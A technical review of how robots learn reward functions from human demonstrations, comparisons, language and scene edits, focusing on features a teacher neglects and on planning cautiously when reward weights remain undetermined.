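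An experimenter read the robot's words aloud. In every condition, participants gave three demonstrations for each of two tasks. The neglected feature was distance to a person in one task and distance to the laptop in the other. They could choose any of eight target positions.

The study tested the request for demonstrations but not the detector, because the explanation always named the correct feature. Participants also all started with the same set of demonstrations, so they were filling gaps in that set rather than correcting their own neglect. We therefore don't know how often the detector would identify a feature that a real teacher had overlooked.

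The table shows the average change in reward after the new demonstrations, as a fraction of the range of true rewards among the test trajectories. The weighted fit has separate attention coefficients. Workload is on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Condition | Change with ordinary fit | Change with weighted fit | Workload | Preferred by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | −0.018 | not significantly different from explanation | 28.1 | 2 people |
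| Rollout | −0.016 | not significantly different from explanation | 28.3 | 5 people |
| Explanation | −0.017 | +0.021 | 25.6 | 5 people |

The paper mainly compares a gain of 0.021 for explanations with losses of 0.018 and 0.016 for the other two conditions. Both differences are highly significant, although the gain is only about 2% of the range. But this comparison uses the weighted fit for explanations and the ordinary fit for the other conditions. With the ordinary fit, the extra demonstrations made the learned reward slightly worse in all three conditions, and explanations did no better than the others. Switching to the weighted fit improved the explanation result by 0.038, almost all of the 0.039 gap between the explanation and unguided conditions.

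When Merker and colleagues applied the weighted fit to all three conditions, explanations still gave the best results, but the differences were no longer significant. They argue that the weighted fit is justified only after an explanation, because otherwise the program has no information about what the teacher was attending to. This is a reasonable argument for using the two together, since participants in the rollout condition often misidentified the neglected feature, and it would have been wrong to assume that they were concentrating on it.

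An explanation justifies having the program treat the new demonstrations differently, and most of the measured gain came from that change in treatment. The study therefore does not establish that explanations produce better demonstrations, though with only 12 participants it could easily have missed a modest improvement.

The study's instructions also gave the weighted fit an advantage it wouldn't always have. They told everyone to keep the mug away from electronics and people, so it was safe to assume that any variation in the earlier demonstrations was due to neglect. The true reward used for scoring gave all four features equal weight. If a participant had been indifferent to the laptop, the program would have discarded the earlier evidence of that indifference and relied on three new runs, made after the participant was asked to focus on the laptop.

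Participants had instructions to focus only on what the robot didn't understand, and after an explanation they became less consistent on the other features. But they also differed more from each other in their distance from the laptop, because some aimed for the greatest distance and others for a safe one. The standard deviation between participants was 0.137, compared with 0.062 in the unguided condition, a nearly fivefold increase in variance. A detector that pooled demonstrations from several teachers would therefore measure more neglect of the laptop after the request than before.

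The researchers had also expected explanations to reduce workload and to be the most popular option, but the results supported neither prediction. The small difference in workload was not significant, perhaps because participants guided the same arm through much the same movement in every condition. Explanations and rollouts were equally popular. Some participants liked having a specific direction, while one who preferred rollouts found it easier to make a small change to a path the robot had just shown. Showing the path and naming the feature would give teachers both kinds of help, but the study didn't test the combination.

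### Asking first whether the feature matters

Merker and colleagues suggest that a future version could name the uncertain features and ask the teacher whether they matter before requesting any demonstrations. This would fill the largest gap in the current procedure. If the teacher replies that the laptop is about to be recycled, the robot can immediately set the laptop's reward weight to zero. The answer reflects what this teacher wants, whereas the filter can only estimate what a typical person would want.

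People seem to accept a robot's questions about features. *A survey of robot learning from demonstrations for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) describes experiments in which participants thought a robot was smartest when it asked directly about features, such as whether to keep a certain orientation at the start. In *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018), Basu, Singhal and Dragan found that a program got more information more quickly when it asked about features as well as asking people to compare two trajectories.

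A yes-or-no answer doesn't show how much the teacher cares about a feature, though. A teacher who says "no" may still care a little, like the rail passengers who said they had ignored wifi but would still pay £1 for it. A "yes" could come from Ana, whose weight is −0.2, or from Ben, whose weight is −4. To tell these apart, the robot still needs demonstrations in which laptop distance and tilt conflict. Asking what the teacher wants would also help. The question "Should I stay as far from the laptop as I can, or is there a distance that's far enough?" would have revealed the two ways participants interpreted the robot's request.

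The question also works for an unexercised feature, because the teacher can answer it even if they had no choice of path. Measuring the weight would still require moving the laptop. The robot would have to either ask about relevant features with suspiciously low variance as well as those with high variance, or use the curvature test to find the features that the layout left undetermined.

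## Can comparisons, language or edited scenes supply the missing signal?

Asking for more demonstrations gives more work to a teacher who has already had trouble attending to everything at once. Instead, the robot can show the teacher two paths and ask which is better, or the teacher can say what they want in words or move the objects on the table.

### Choosing between two paths

A comparison follows the same Boltzmann formula as a choice between two paths, except that the robot picks both paths. It can pick two that differ in their distance from the laptop, even if that distance never varied in the demonstrations. But the attention coefficient β_i still multiplies each weight, so if a person watches only the rim of the cup when comparing the paths, their answer gives no information about the weight on laptop distance.

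Some pairs are much more useful than others. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, score a question by its *information gain*, which is the robot's uncertainty about the answer minus the person's own average uncertainty about it. A good question is one whose answer the robot can't predict but the person finds easy. Suppose the robot thinks the weight on proximity to the laptop is equally likely to be 0 or −4, and already knows that the weight on tilt is −1. It could ask about:

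- Two identical paths. Neither the robot nor the person can predict the answer, so both uncertainties are 1 bit and the gain is zero.
- Two paths that differ by one unit of proximity to the laptop. The person picks the far path 50% of the time if the weight is 0 and 98% of the time if it is −4. The gain is 0.26 bits.
- The same two paths, but with two extra units of tilt on the far one. The person picks it 12% of the time if the weight is 0 and 88% of the time if it is −4. The gain is 0.47 bits.

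Bıyık and colleagues prove that an older rule, designed to remove as many candidate weights as possible, gives its top score to the question with identical paths.

The robot also needs a starting belief, which the method in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) takes from demonstrations and then refines with comparisons. That starting belief can be badly wrong if the teacher neglected a feature. Suppose a teacher with a true weight of −4 wasn't thinking about the laptop and, in ten runs, took each of two routes five times. If the program assumes the teacher was paying full attention, those runs favour a weight of 0 over −4 by about 570,000 to 1. Each answer in favour of the far path in the second question above shifts the odds back towards −4 by a factor of just under 2, so it takes 20 such answers to make them even. With the third question, it takes seven.

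Merker and colleagues remove this false confidence before the first question. *Asking Smarter Questions* takes its list of well-covered, neglected and irrelevant features from their earlier variance test and language-model filter. The program approximates its belief about the weights with a normal distribution and edits it:

- For well-covered features, it keeps the average and spread that it learned from the demonstrations.
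- For neglected features, it discards what the demonstrations implied and makes the belief flat.
- For irrelevant features, it centres the belief on zero. The belief is tighter the more often a language model called the feature irrelevant in ten separate queries.

The robot then asks the question with the greatest information gain. Most of the remaining uncertainty is about the neglected features, so it tends to pick paths that differ in those features.

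The researchers tested this on simulated people in the coffee scene and in a second scene, where the arm carries a sharp utensil past a stove and a person. Averaged over 20 combinations of scene and neglected features, the learned reward scored 13.0% higher than with standard active learning after 5 questions, and 11.3% higher after 10. The largest gap, 30.8%, came after 4 questions in the stove scene, when the neglected features were the distance to the person and the direction the utensil pointed. Holding only the irrelevant features near zero gave a smaller improvement, so much of the gain probably came from discarding the misleading evidence about neglected features.

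If the program wrongly lists a well-covered feature as neglected, the edit throws away good evidence, and the learned reward starts out worse until the answers replace that evidence.

### Telling people what to look at

Merker and colleagues also had the robot name the neglected feature and ask people to focus on it while comparing. The program then sets β to zero for every other feature. This gives cleaner evidence about the laptop but removes the evidence about how people weigh the laptop against other features.

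For example, Ana's weight on proximity to the laptop is −0.2 and Ben's is −4. Both have a weight of −1 on tilt, and full attention is 50. The robot asks each of them to choose between a path close to the laptop and a path far from it that has one extra unit of tilt. If they consider both features, Ana picks the close path and Ben picks the far one, so a single question distinguishes them. If they consider only the laptop, both pick the far path practically every time. Their answers then show only that both prefer to keep the cup away from the laptop.

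In the simulations with one neglected feature, this loss made the learned reward worse over time, with the score peaking after a few questions and then falling. The program requires the squares of the weights to add up to at most 1. As the answers increase the size of the laptop's weight, the other weights have to shrink, although no answer has suggested that they should. Suppose the true weights are −0.6 for the laptop and −0.8 for tilt. If a run of consistent answers pushes the laptop's weight to −0.9, the weight on tilt can't be larger in size than 0.44. The laptop then seems to matter about twice as much as tilt, when it really matters three quarters as much. With two neglected features, the scores with and without the request stayed close together, perhaps because the answers still showed how people traded those two features against each other.

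Twelve people then answered ten questions in each of two tasks, with the edited belief, the request to focus, both or neither. The edited belief (F = 126.7) and the request (F = 71.9) each significantly improved the learned reward, where F compares an effect with the unexplained variation in the data. Each helped about equally on its own, and together they improved the reward by more than the sum of their separate gains (F = 15.3 for the interaction, p = 0.002).

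These results are for ideal conditions, because the researchers gave the program the true list of neglected features. As in their earlier robot study, they also told participants what to value and had them fill gaps in someone else's demonstrations, in this case a simulated teacher's.

When the robot started from the unedited belief, the request eventually hindered learning from simulated people but improved it for real ones. One likely reason is that simulated people attend to everything even without the request, so it never corrects an oversight, while a real person may well miss the laptop until somebody mentions it. The study also stopped at ten questions, which may be too early for the lost trade-offs to matter much.

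The request lowered participants' workload from about 25 to 17 on a 100-point scale and made the questions easier to answer, but participants did not significantly prefer it. One participant wasn't "sure how much to prioritize" the named feature over the others. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the request as the robot's estimate of the neglected weight becomes more certain, but leave that for future work. Participants rated the physical demand of comparisons at 3.8 out of 100, while a separate group who had guided the arm by hand rated the physical demand of that task at 31.7. Overall workload did not differ significantly between the groups.

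### Comparisons in imagined scenes

A person comparing two paths can only express preferences about differences that the scene allows. When Merker and colleagues had a real robot arm carry a knife through a kitchen, few of the available paths stayed clear of both the stove and a cat, so few comparisons could teach the robot to balance the two. If the laptop is at the far edge of the table, no two paths will differ in their distance from it.

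*CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by changing the scene on a screen. For each layout, the program samples several possible sets of weights, plans the best path for each set and finds the pair of paths that would be most informative to compare. It searches for the layout with the most informative pair. The idea is the same as choosing environments for a demonstrator, but nobody has to rearrange a real table.

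In a simulated task where a robot arm carries coffee over a table with a laptop, a phone and other objects, the new method learned a reward whose correlation with the true reward reached 0.979. A method that stayed in one layout stalled at around 0.6. The two methods also chose paths differently, so the gap may not come only from the layout search. But removing only that search from the new method still made it less accurate or slower.

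In a study with 25 people, six questions gave a median correlation of 0.97 on the table task, compared with 0.51 for the single layout. Random paths in random layouts gave 0.75, which was not significantly worse. As in Merker and colleagues' study, the researchers told participants what to prefer, in this case keeping the robot from passing over electronics.

### Asking for a reason

An answer to a comparison contains at most one bit of information and doesn't show which feature decided it. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a person who always prefers a large red box to a small blue one. Colour alone fits every answer, so a program could learn to prefer red and then pick a small red box over a large blue one. If the person adds "because it picks up the large box", the answer also shows that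 size was the reason. The paper's method trains the reward to account for the preference using the part of a path's description that matches the stated reason. The resulting reward was up to 1.5 times as accurate as those learned by other methods when the test conditions differed from those in training.

In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), people name the aspects they want to compare, such as speed or safety, and give a separate preference for each. These separate preferences show which path they consider safer and which they consider faster, but can't show how much speed they would give up for safety.

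Reasons can also mislead a program if it treats everything the person leaves out as irrelevant. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) does this deliberately to learn more from each answer. Suppose a teacher prefers a level path close to the laptop to a tilted path far from it, "because the cup stays level". The program then adds an invented comparison in which the two paths swap their laptop distances, and assumes that the teacher would still choose the level one. For any given weight on tilt, the real and invented answers together fit best when the laptop's weight is exactly zero. If the teacher just forgot to mention the laptop, the program wrongly treats the omission as evidence that they don't care about it.

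In a study where 36 people judged mushrooms, Peng and colleagues found that the method learned faster than ordinary comparisons. However, the participants applied reward functions the researchers had given them, so the study did not test what happens when people overlook something they care about.

### Instructions that say what matters

A teacher can also describe what they want while demonstrating. Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, use a language model to turn an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop" into a *mask*. Nineteen numbers describe each state of their cup task, including the positions of the gripper, the laptop and a person. The mask m_j is 1 if number j matters for the instruction and 0 if it doesn't. The program fits the demonstrations while keeping down a penalty,

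Σ_j (1 − m_j) |r(s with number j changed) − r(s)|,

where r(s) is the learned reward for state s. The penalty grows if changing an irrelevant number changes the reward.

Language helps most when features move together. If the laptop's owner always sits right behind it, demonstrations may determine only that the weights on the laptop and the owner add up to −2. An instruction that mentions only the laptop sets the owner's weight to zero, so the laptop's weight must be −2. But if the laptop was out of reach in every demonstration, the instruction only allows the reward to depend on the laptop and leaves its weight undetermined.

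The researchers simulated people who, for each of five features, wanted more of it, wanted less of it or didn't care. Excluding the person who cares about nothing, there are 3⁵ − 1 = 242 possible preferences. The researchers measured how often the learned reward picked the better of two new paths. The method did up to 15% better than one that used the instruction without a mask, and it needed up to 4.7 times less data. But every nonzero weight was +1 or −1, so the simulations didn't test whether the method can learn that the laptop matters twice as much as tilt. The researchers also generated the instructions from the true preferences, so they didn't test a teacher who forgets to mention the laptop.

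Language models sometimes produce wrong masks. In a test with preferences about a single feature, masks from clear instructions kept everything relevant, but about a fifth of what they kept was irrelevant. With vague instructions such as "Stay away", almost half of what they kept was irrelevant, and they left out 9% of what was relevant. The penalty still works fairly well despite such errors because it discourages the program from using a number that the mask wrongly excludes but doesn't prevent it. Deleting the excluded numbers instead led to poor performance with the language model's masks, especially with more demonstrations.

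Hwang and colleagues interpret a vague instruction by having a language model compare the demonstration with the shortest path. If the teacher says "Stay away" and the arm swings wide of the laptop, the teacher probably meant the laptop. This method recovered the right instruction 76.4% of the time, but it depends on the demonstration showing the preference. If the teacher meant the laptop but was watching the rim of the cup, the arm may have moved away from something else by chance.

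For a test on a real robot arm, two experts gave 1,200 demonstrations of 50 preferences. The researchers measured how much true reward the robot lost by choosing the path that the learned reward ranked highest. This loss was 59.4% lower with correct masks than with no masks, and 44.8% lower with the language model's masks. Errors in the language model's masks therefore removed about a quarter of the improvement. The experts were demonstrating preferences on request, so they had less reason to overlook a feature than an ordinary teacher would.

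### Can words supply the weight?

*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes a system that uses language only to choose the features, and uses demonstrations to set the weights. When told "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", the system can add distance from the laptop to its list of features, broaden that feature to distance from electronics, and remove distance from a bowl. It does not use the extra information in "Stay even further away from the laptop". According to the paper, the language model's common sense works for widely shared preferences but fails for personal or unusual ones. A teacher who is about to recycle their laptop would have such a preference.

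Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *QuickLAP*, do try to get a number from words. When a person pushes the robot and says something at the same time, one language model picks out the relevant features. A second estimates how much each weight should change, μ_i, and how confident it is. The program combines these with the change in the feature caused by the push, Δφ_i:

new θ_i = old θ_i + (σ_i² Δφ_i + μ_i) / (Λ_i σ_i² + 1).

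σ_i² is small when the language model is confident, and Λ_i is large for features the words don't concern. The weight changes by about μ_i if σ_i² is close to zero, so the push has little effect, and by about Δφ_i / Λ_i if σ_i² is very large, so the words have little effect.

Knowing which features matter can still leave most of the error in the learned weights. In a simulated arm task, the error was 0.1018 with pushes alone. Using language only to select the relevant features barely reduced it, to 0.1000, while adding the estimated changes reduced it to 0.0444. Selecting features helped more in a driving task with a traffic cone and a puddle, cutting the error from 0.59 to 0.30, but the full method cut it to 0.08.

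The language model still estimates the size of the change from what the words usually mean. Ana and Ben might both say "Stay away from the laptop", but Ben might care 20 times as much. With no other evidence, the program would give both of them the same weight. Abi Nader and colleagues assume that the language model's estimates are right on average and acknowledge that calibrating them is an open problem. In their study, the 15 non-experts often used indirect phrases such as "move to the right lane", and the version that relied on language for its updates did worse than the one that also used pushes.

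### Moving the laptop instead of the arm

Pushing the arm away from a laptop can change several features at once, like the push that tipped the cup. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) suggest having the robot replay the same path while the person rearranges the objects until the path is acceptable. Since the arm's movement hasn't changed, only the moved objects can explain the improvement.

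In one of their tests, a cup stood next to the laptop, and the arm needed to avoid only the laptop. Moving the arm away from one object also moved it away from the other, so none of the models could learn from such corrections that only the laptop mattered. All of them learned to avoid the area around both objects. When the researchers moved the laptop away from the cup, one model learned a feature close to the true one.

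That model describes a scene by the position of the gripper relative to each object. Sliding the laptop 10 cm to the right changes the gripper's position relative to the laptop just as moving the gripper 10 cm to the left would, but doesn't change its position relative to the other objects. Two other models, which had to learn these relations, learned to avoid too wide an area. An older model couldn't connect the feature to the laptop at all. Edited scenes therefore help only if the model represents objects suitably.

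The researchers made all the edits themselves, so we don't know whether ordinary users would move the right object. A teacher who isn't thinking about the laptop has no reason to move it. The tests also measured how well the models learned the feature, not its weight.

Ngui and colleagues suggest that an edit could reveal the weight if the person stops as soon as the path becomes acceptable. For example, suppose the only alternative to the robot's path is a detour with half a unit of extra tilt. The teacher slides the laptop away until they no longer think the detour is worthwhile. If the direct path is then 0.25 units closer to the laptop than the detour, the two penalties are equal:

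0.25 |θ_laptop| = 0.5 |θ_tilt|.

The laptop therefore matters twice as much as tilt. Ngui and colleagues leave this way of recovering weights to future work. It would require people to stop moving the laptop at the right point, but many would probably move it well out of the way to be safe.

### What each kind of feedback reveals

The table assumes that the teacher cares about the laptop and is thinking about it.

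| Feedback | That it matters | Sign of its weight | Weight relative to tilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison where only laptop distance differs | yes | yes | no |
| Comparisons that set laptop distance against tilt | yes, if some involve little tilt | yes | yes, if the teacher considers both |
| The same comparisons, looking only at the laptop | yes | yes | no |
| Mask from an instruction | yes, if the teacher mentions it | no, though the wording may show it | no |
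| Weight change estimated from words | yes, if the teacher mentions it | yes | only as a language model's estimate |
| Moving the laptop out of the way | yes | yes | no |
| Moving it until the path is just acceptable | yes | yes | in principle |

Instructions and edits are of little use when the teacher has forgotten the laptop, because they rely on the teacher to raise the subject. With comparisons, the robot can raise it. To measure the weight, the robot should ask the teacher to keep both the laptop and the tilt in mind, and then vary how much extra tilt the far path needs. Suppose the most extra tilt the teacher would accept is between 0 and 8 units. If the teacher answers consistently, the robot can start at 4 units and halve the range with each answer, narrowing it to a quarter of a unit after five questions. If the real table has no paths with the right amounts of tilt and distance,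 the robot can show the teacher an imagined table that does.

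## What should a system do while a weight is undetermined?

Asking the teacher takes time, and the teacher may not be there to answer. Meanwhile, the robot still has to carry coffee, so its program needs either a value for θ_laptop or a rule for planning without one. Many programs fill in a value, and their output doesn't show that it came from outside the demonstrations.

### What common methods fill in

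| Method | What happens to an undetermined laptop weight | What this assumes about the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Fit that penalises large weights | It becomes zero | They don't care about the laptop |
| Bayesian fit | It keeps its prior distribution | They resemble the people the programmer had in mind |
| Flexible reward model | Something that varied along with laptop distance may take its place | They care about the substitute |
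| Search for all fitting rewards, then pick one | It depends on how the solver breaks ties | Nothing in particular |
| The same search, with a penalty on undemonstrated behaviour | Going near the laptop counts as bad | They stayed away on purpose |

The demonstrations support none of these assumptions. The Bayesian default at least keeps the spread of the prior, which shows that the program has learned nothing about the laptop, but fast approximations can misstate that spread. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) checked two of them against a slow but accurate method on 100 small random grids. The older one, AVRIL, has a setting for how tightly it ties rewards to the value of actions. If the setting is too low, the distribution returns to the prior, and if it is too high, the distribution shrinks towards a single value. Even when tuned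 on separate grids, AVRIL gave 90% ranges that contained the true reward in only 52% of states, compared with 90% for the paper's own method.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* includes an optional penalty on undemonstrated behaviour. Without it, the search can return a constant reward, under which all behaviour is equally good. The penalty requires a margin δ against every action that no demonstrator took. If at least one demonstrator was optimal, a robot that spends a fraction m of its time on such actions falls short of the best achievable reward by at least δm. This keeps the cup away from a laptop that nobody approached, and also from an empty corner of the table that nobody had a reason to visit.

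### Flexible models and misleading correlates

A neural network that learns a reward from raw measurements, rather than from a short list of features, can fit the same data in many more ways. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) was the first systematic study of what such a network learns from comparisons. The researchers trained networks on 52,326 comparisons for each of three simulated robot tasks. A known reward generated the answers, and the networks' inputs contained all the information needed to infer that reward. The researchers then trained one robot on the learned reward and another on the true one.

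| Task | New comparisons predicted correctly | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learned rewards gave higher scores to the failing behaviour than to the behaviour that worked, so poor training of the robots doesn't explain the failures. In the feeding task, the spoon nearly always approached the mouth from the front, so its distance from the mouth and the signed difference in their positions rose and fell together. The network learned to reward a lower signed difference, and the robot moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head. The reaching arm learned to spin because fast joint movement had coincided slightly more often with high reward.

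This resembles the case of the laptop and its owner, whose separate weights the demonstrations couldn't determine. Dividing the weight wrongly between two features does no harm while they vary together, but maximising the learned reward pushes a robot towards states where they don't. The reaching task isn't a perfect example of non-identifiability, though. Removing its irrelevant inputs also slightly improved accuracy on new comparisons, so the data contained some evidence against the wrong reward, but it was too weak for the network to use.

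High accuracy on new comparisons did not prevent bad behaviour, and some networks with 99.5% accuracy led to worse behaviour than others with 98.5%. Tien and colleagues also tried penalising the robot for straying from the training data, which made performance even worse.

Later work has mostly tried to supply the missing information. In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) built six small test tasks. In some, the agent carries a glass of water that stops rippling when the agent stands still, which it usually does at the goal, so a program can mistake calm water for the goal. Their method chooses the most informative runs for a person to rank. On a task with lava, it raised the average return from 8.7 to 17.7, but the researchers say the statistical evidence is not particularly strong because they ran only five repetitions.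 In the study with the red and blue boxes, Hwang and colleagues found that stated reasons also helped robots perform up to twice as well on new tasks. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) addresses the same failure in reward models for language models, which can learn to score an answer by its length or style.

### A detour that costs 0.3

Suppose the program does track its uncertainty and assigns equal probability to weights of −2, 0 and +2 on laptop proximity. The laptop is now near the direct path, which passes one unit closer to it than a detour would. The detour requires extra tilt, which reduces the reward by 0.3.

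| Path | Reward if θ = −2 | Reward if θ = 0 | Reward if θ = +2 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | −2 | 0 | +2 | 0 | −2 |
| Detour | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 |

A planner that maximises expected reward takes the direct path, as it would if it knew the teacher was indifferent. Reward is linear in the weights, so expected reward depends only on the average weight, and tracking the uncertainty around that average doesn't change the plan. A planner that maximises worst-case reward takes the detour.

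If we rule out +2, since hardly anybody wants coffee near a laptop, and make −2 and 0 equally likely, the direct path's average falls to −1 and both planners take the detour. This result comes mostly from knowing the weight's sign, which is also the easiest thing to learn about a weight. Even if +2 remains possible, the expected-value planner takes the detour when −2 is more than 15 percentage points likelier than +2.

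The size of the weight matters only near the point where the two paths are equally good. Ana, whose weight is −0.2, prefers the direct path, because the detour loses her 0.3 in reward and saves her only 0.2. Ben, at −4, prefers the detour, as does anyone whose weight is below −0.3.

### Inverse Reward Design

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applies similar reasoning to rewards that people write down. An engineer designs a reward for a robot that will cross dirt and grass. She doesn't expect lava, so she gives it no penalty. If the robot later meets lava and follows her reward literally, it will drive straight across.

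Inverse Reward Design treats the stated reward only as evidence about what the engineer wants in the environments she had in mind. It assumes that

P(stated reward | θ) ∝ exp(κ × average true reward of the resulting behaviour in the training environment),

where θ contains the true weights and κ expresses how reliably she designs rewards. No path in the training environment crosses lava, so the true weight on lava has no effect on this probability. The program's belief about that weight stays at the prior, even though the engineer wrote down a zero.

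One of the paper's approximations reduces this problem to IRL. The program computes how a robot would behave in the training environment under the stated reward, treats that behaviour as κ demonstrations, and runs maximum-entropy IRL on them. Lava is then a feature the demonstrations never exercise, like a laptop at the far edge of the table. To choose a path, the program samples weight vectors from its posterior and maximises reward under the worst of them.

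The researchers tested this in a grid world called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, while the test maps also had 5% lava. There were four conditions:

- *Side effects*: the robot can recognise lava, but the stated reward doesn't penalise it.
- *Reward hacking*: two sensors agree about every cell in training, but in the test, lava looks like grass to one and like the target to the other.
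- *Raw observations*: the robot has 50 measurements of each cell and no lava detector. The designer fits a reward to 1,000 examples of dirt, grass and target.
- *Classified terrain*: a classifier first labels every cell as dirt, grass or target, and the reward depends on the label.

With Inverse Reward Design and cautious planning, the robot entered lava less often than when it took the reward literally. It avoided lava reliably when it had simple terrain indicators, and nearly as reliably with raw observations. Classified terrain was much harder for every method, because the classifier often labelled at least one lava cell as a target.

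Unlike expected-value planning, worst-case planning can choose differently depending on where we set a feature's zero point. In the cup example, we measured proximity relative to the detour. If we measure it relative to the direct path instead, the direct path scores 0 whatever the weight, while the detour scores −0.3 − θ, or −2.3 in the worst case. The planner now takes the direct path, although the table and the teacher haven't changed.

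Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore compared several reference points, including the robot's starting state and the average features of good behaviour in training. The training average worked best, probably because the test maps were similar to the training maps. In the cup example, this reference point favours the detour, because the laptop was out of reach in training and passing close to it would be unusual. They also found it safer to pick the worst weights separately at each step than once for the whole path, since a small sample may contain no single weight vector that is bad for every kind of terrain.

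Inverse Reward Design handles lava that the engineer never encountered, but not lava that she overlooked. If the training map had contained lava and her reward had sent the robot across it, the program would have inferred that she probably didn't mind. The same problem arises if a teacher neglects the laptop through inattention and the program treats that neglect as indifference. Even a very cautious planner then has no uncertainty to respond to, unless the program first widens its belief, as Merker and colleagues do for neglected features.

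### Minimising the largest possible loss

Inverse Reward Design needs a prior over the weights. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, use only the identified set. They object that most existing methods pick an arbitrary reward from this set and then act as if it were the true one, without estimating how much harm this could do. Their alternative starts from what the reward is for. For each possible output x and each reward r in the set, they define the loss from using x if r is true. They then choose the output whose largest loss is smallest:

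minimise over x: max over r in the identified set of Loss(r, x).

For planning, the loss is the shortfall from the best available path. In the cup example, the direct path scores 1.7 less than the detour if θ = −2, and the detour scores 2.3 less than the direct path if θ = +2. A robot that has to commit to one path and minimizes its largest loss therefore takes the direct one, unlike the worst-case planner in the table. Once we rule out +2, the largest loss is 0.3 for the detour and 1.7 for the direct path, so the robot takes the detour. This rule doesn't depend on the reference point, because it always compares two paths under the same weights. But it counts a missed benefit as heavily as damage, so the sign of the weight matters even more.

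Lazzati and Metelli illustrate the approach with a simulated person, Alice, who values a ball, a square and a triangle on a three-lane road at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. Without access to these values, the program uses six pieces of her feedback to estimate how much she prefers always steering right to always steering left. The true answer is 0.39, but the answers under rewards that fit the feedback range from −0.62 to 1.02. The program therefore reports the midpoint, 0.2, with a possible error of up to 0.82. Choosing one of those rewards arbitrarily could have led to an error of up to 1.64.

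The reported error is arguably more useful than the estimate. Anyone who saw only "0.2" would not know that the range includes negative numbers, so the feedback doesn't establish which policy Alice prefers. Lazzati and Metelli recommend collecting more feedback when the possible error is too large, or accepting a weaker guarantee if no more is available. Their algorithm covers only comparisons between two policies, and the Alice example is a proof of concept with exact knowledge of the environment.

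The approach also needs limits on the rewards. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* shows that without them, the worst-case loss can grow indefinitely whichever policy the robot chooses. If the laptop was never within reach, even a weight of minus a million fits the demonstrations. Somebody has to set the limits, and that choice can determine the plan. The direct path is better if the weight lies between −0.2 and 0, but the detour is better if it lies between −2 and 0. The paper proposes using the average of all the rewards in the bounded set. But if the limits on the laptop's weight are symmetric and nothing else restricts it, that average is zero, and the robot again treats the teacher as indifferent to the laptop.

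### When caution stops the robot

A real table has many objects on it, and a robot whose planner assumes the worst about all of them may never move. Suppose delivering the coffee is worth 10 units and standing still is worth 0. The best route changes six features by one unit each, and each feature's undetermined weight could be −2, 0 or +2. In the worst case the delivery is worth 10 − 12 = −2, so the robot stays where it is. If the six weights are independent and each value is equally likely, the chance of this worst case is 1 in 729.

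Uncertainty about attention makes the problem worse, because every object the teacher seemed to ignore then becomes a possible disaster.

Liampas (2023) found in the simulations for *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* that his cautious robots tended to stay near their starting point, and he describes them as suffering from "blindness to success". Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge the same drawback. A robot that avoids unfamiliar lava will also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold.

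A milder form of caution is to average over the worst 10% of cases instead of planning for the single worst one. In the example with six features, that average is about +3, so the robot delivers the coffee. Bajgar and colleagues tested this criterion on their random grids, where five short demonstrations covered at most 25 of the 64 states. They scaled returns so that random behaviour scored 0 and the best possible behaviour scored 100. With their accurate but slow method, using this criterion raised the average over the worst 10% of plausible rewards from 59.9 to 62.1 and left the true return at about 75. With their fast approximation, it raised the worst-10% average only from 49.0 to 49.7, while the true return fell from 70.8 to 66.9. Both gains in the worst-10% average are smaller than the standard errors, but the fall in true return is about twice the standard error of either figure.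 The best policy under the true reward had a worst-10% average of −4.1, because it crossed states about which the demonstrations gave no information.

Prior knowledge about which features matter also helps. If we can assume four of the six features are irrelevant, the worst case for the delivery rises from −2 to +6. The language-model filter of Merker and colleagues could identify the irrelevant features, at least for a typical teacher.

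Another answer is to measure everything against a baseline that we already consider acceptable. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, assume that the true reward has a correlation of r with a known stand-in along the paths of some reference policy. They then plan for the worst reward that fits this assumption. In standardised units, the robot's guaranteed improvement over the reference policy is

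r × (gain in the stand-in reward) − √(1 − r²) × (penalty for departing from the reference policy).

The reference policy scores exactly zero, so the robot always has an option no worse than the baseline. It departs from the baseline only when the expected gain outweighs the penalty. In five test environments, this gave better worst-case rewards than an earlier method that relied on a single stand-in. But the guarantee covers only places where the reference policy sometimes goes, since the reward anywhere else could be arbitrarily bad. The baseline also has to be acceptable. Standing still, for example, is less sensible for an arm holding hot coffee over a keyboard than for an empty gripper.

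Finally, the robot can ask the teacher about the weight, but only when the answer could change its plan. If the weight is equally likely to be −2 or 0, the robot takes the detour without asking and scores −0.3. If it knew the weight, it would need the detour only half the time and would average −0.15, so a reliable answer would raise its average score by 0.15. If the detour lowered the score by 2.5, the robot would take the direct path whatever the teacher said, so asking would not help. Asking also doesn't help with objects too far from the path to be affected. Under this rule, the robot can leave most undetermined weights unresolved.

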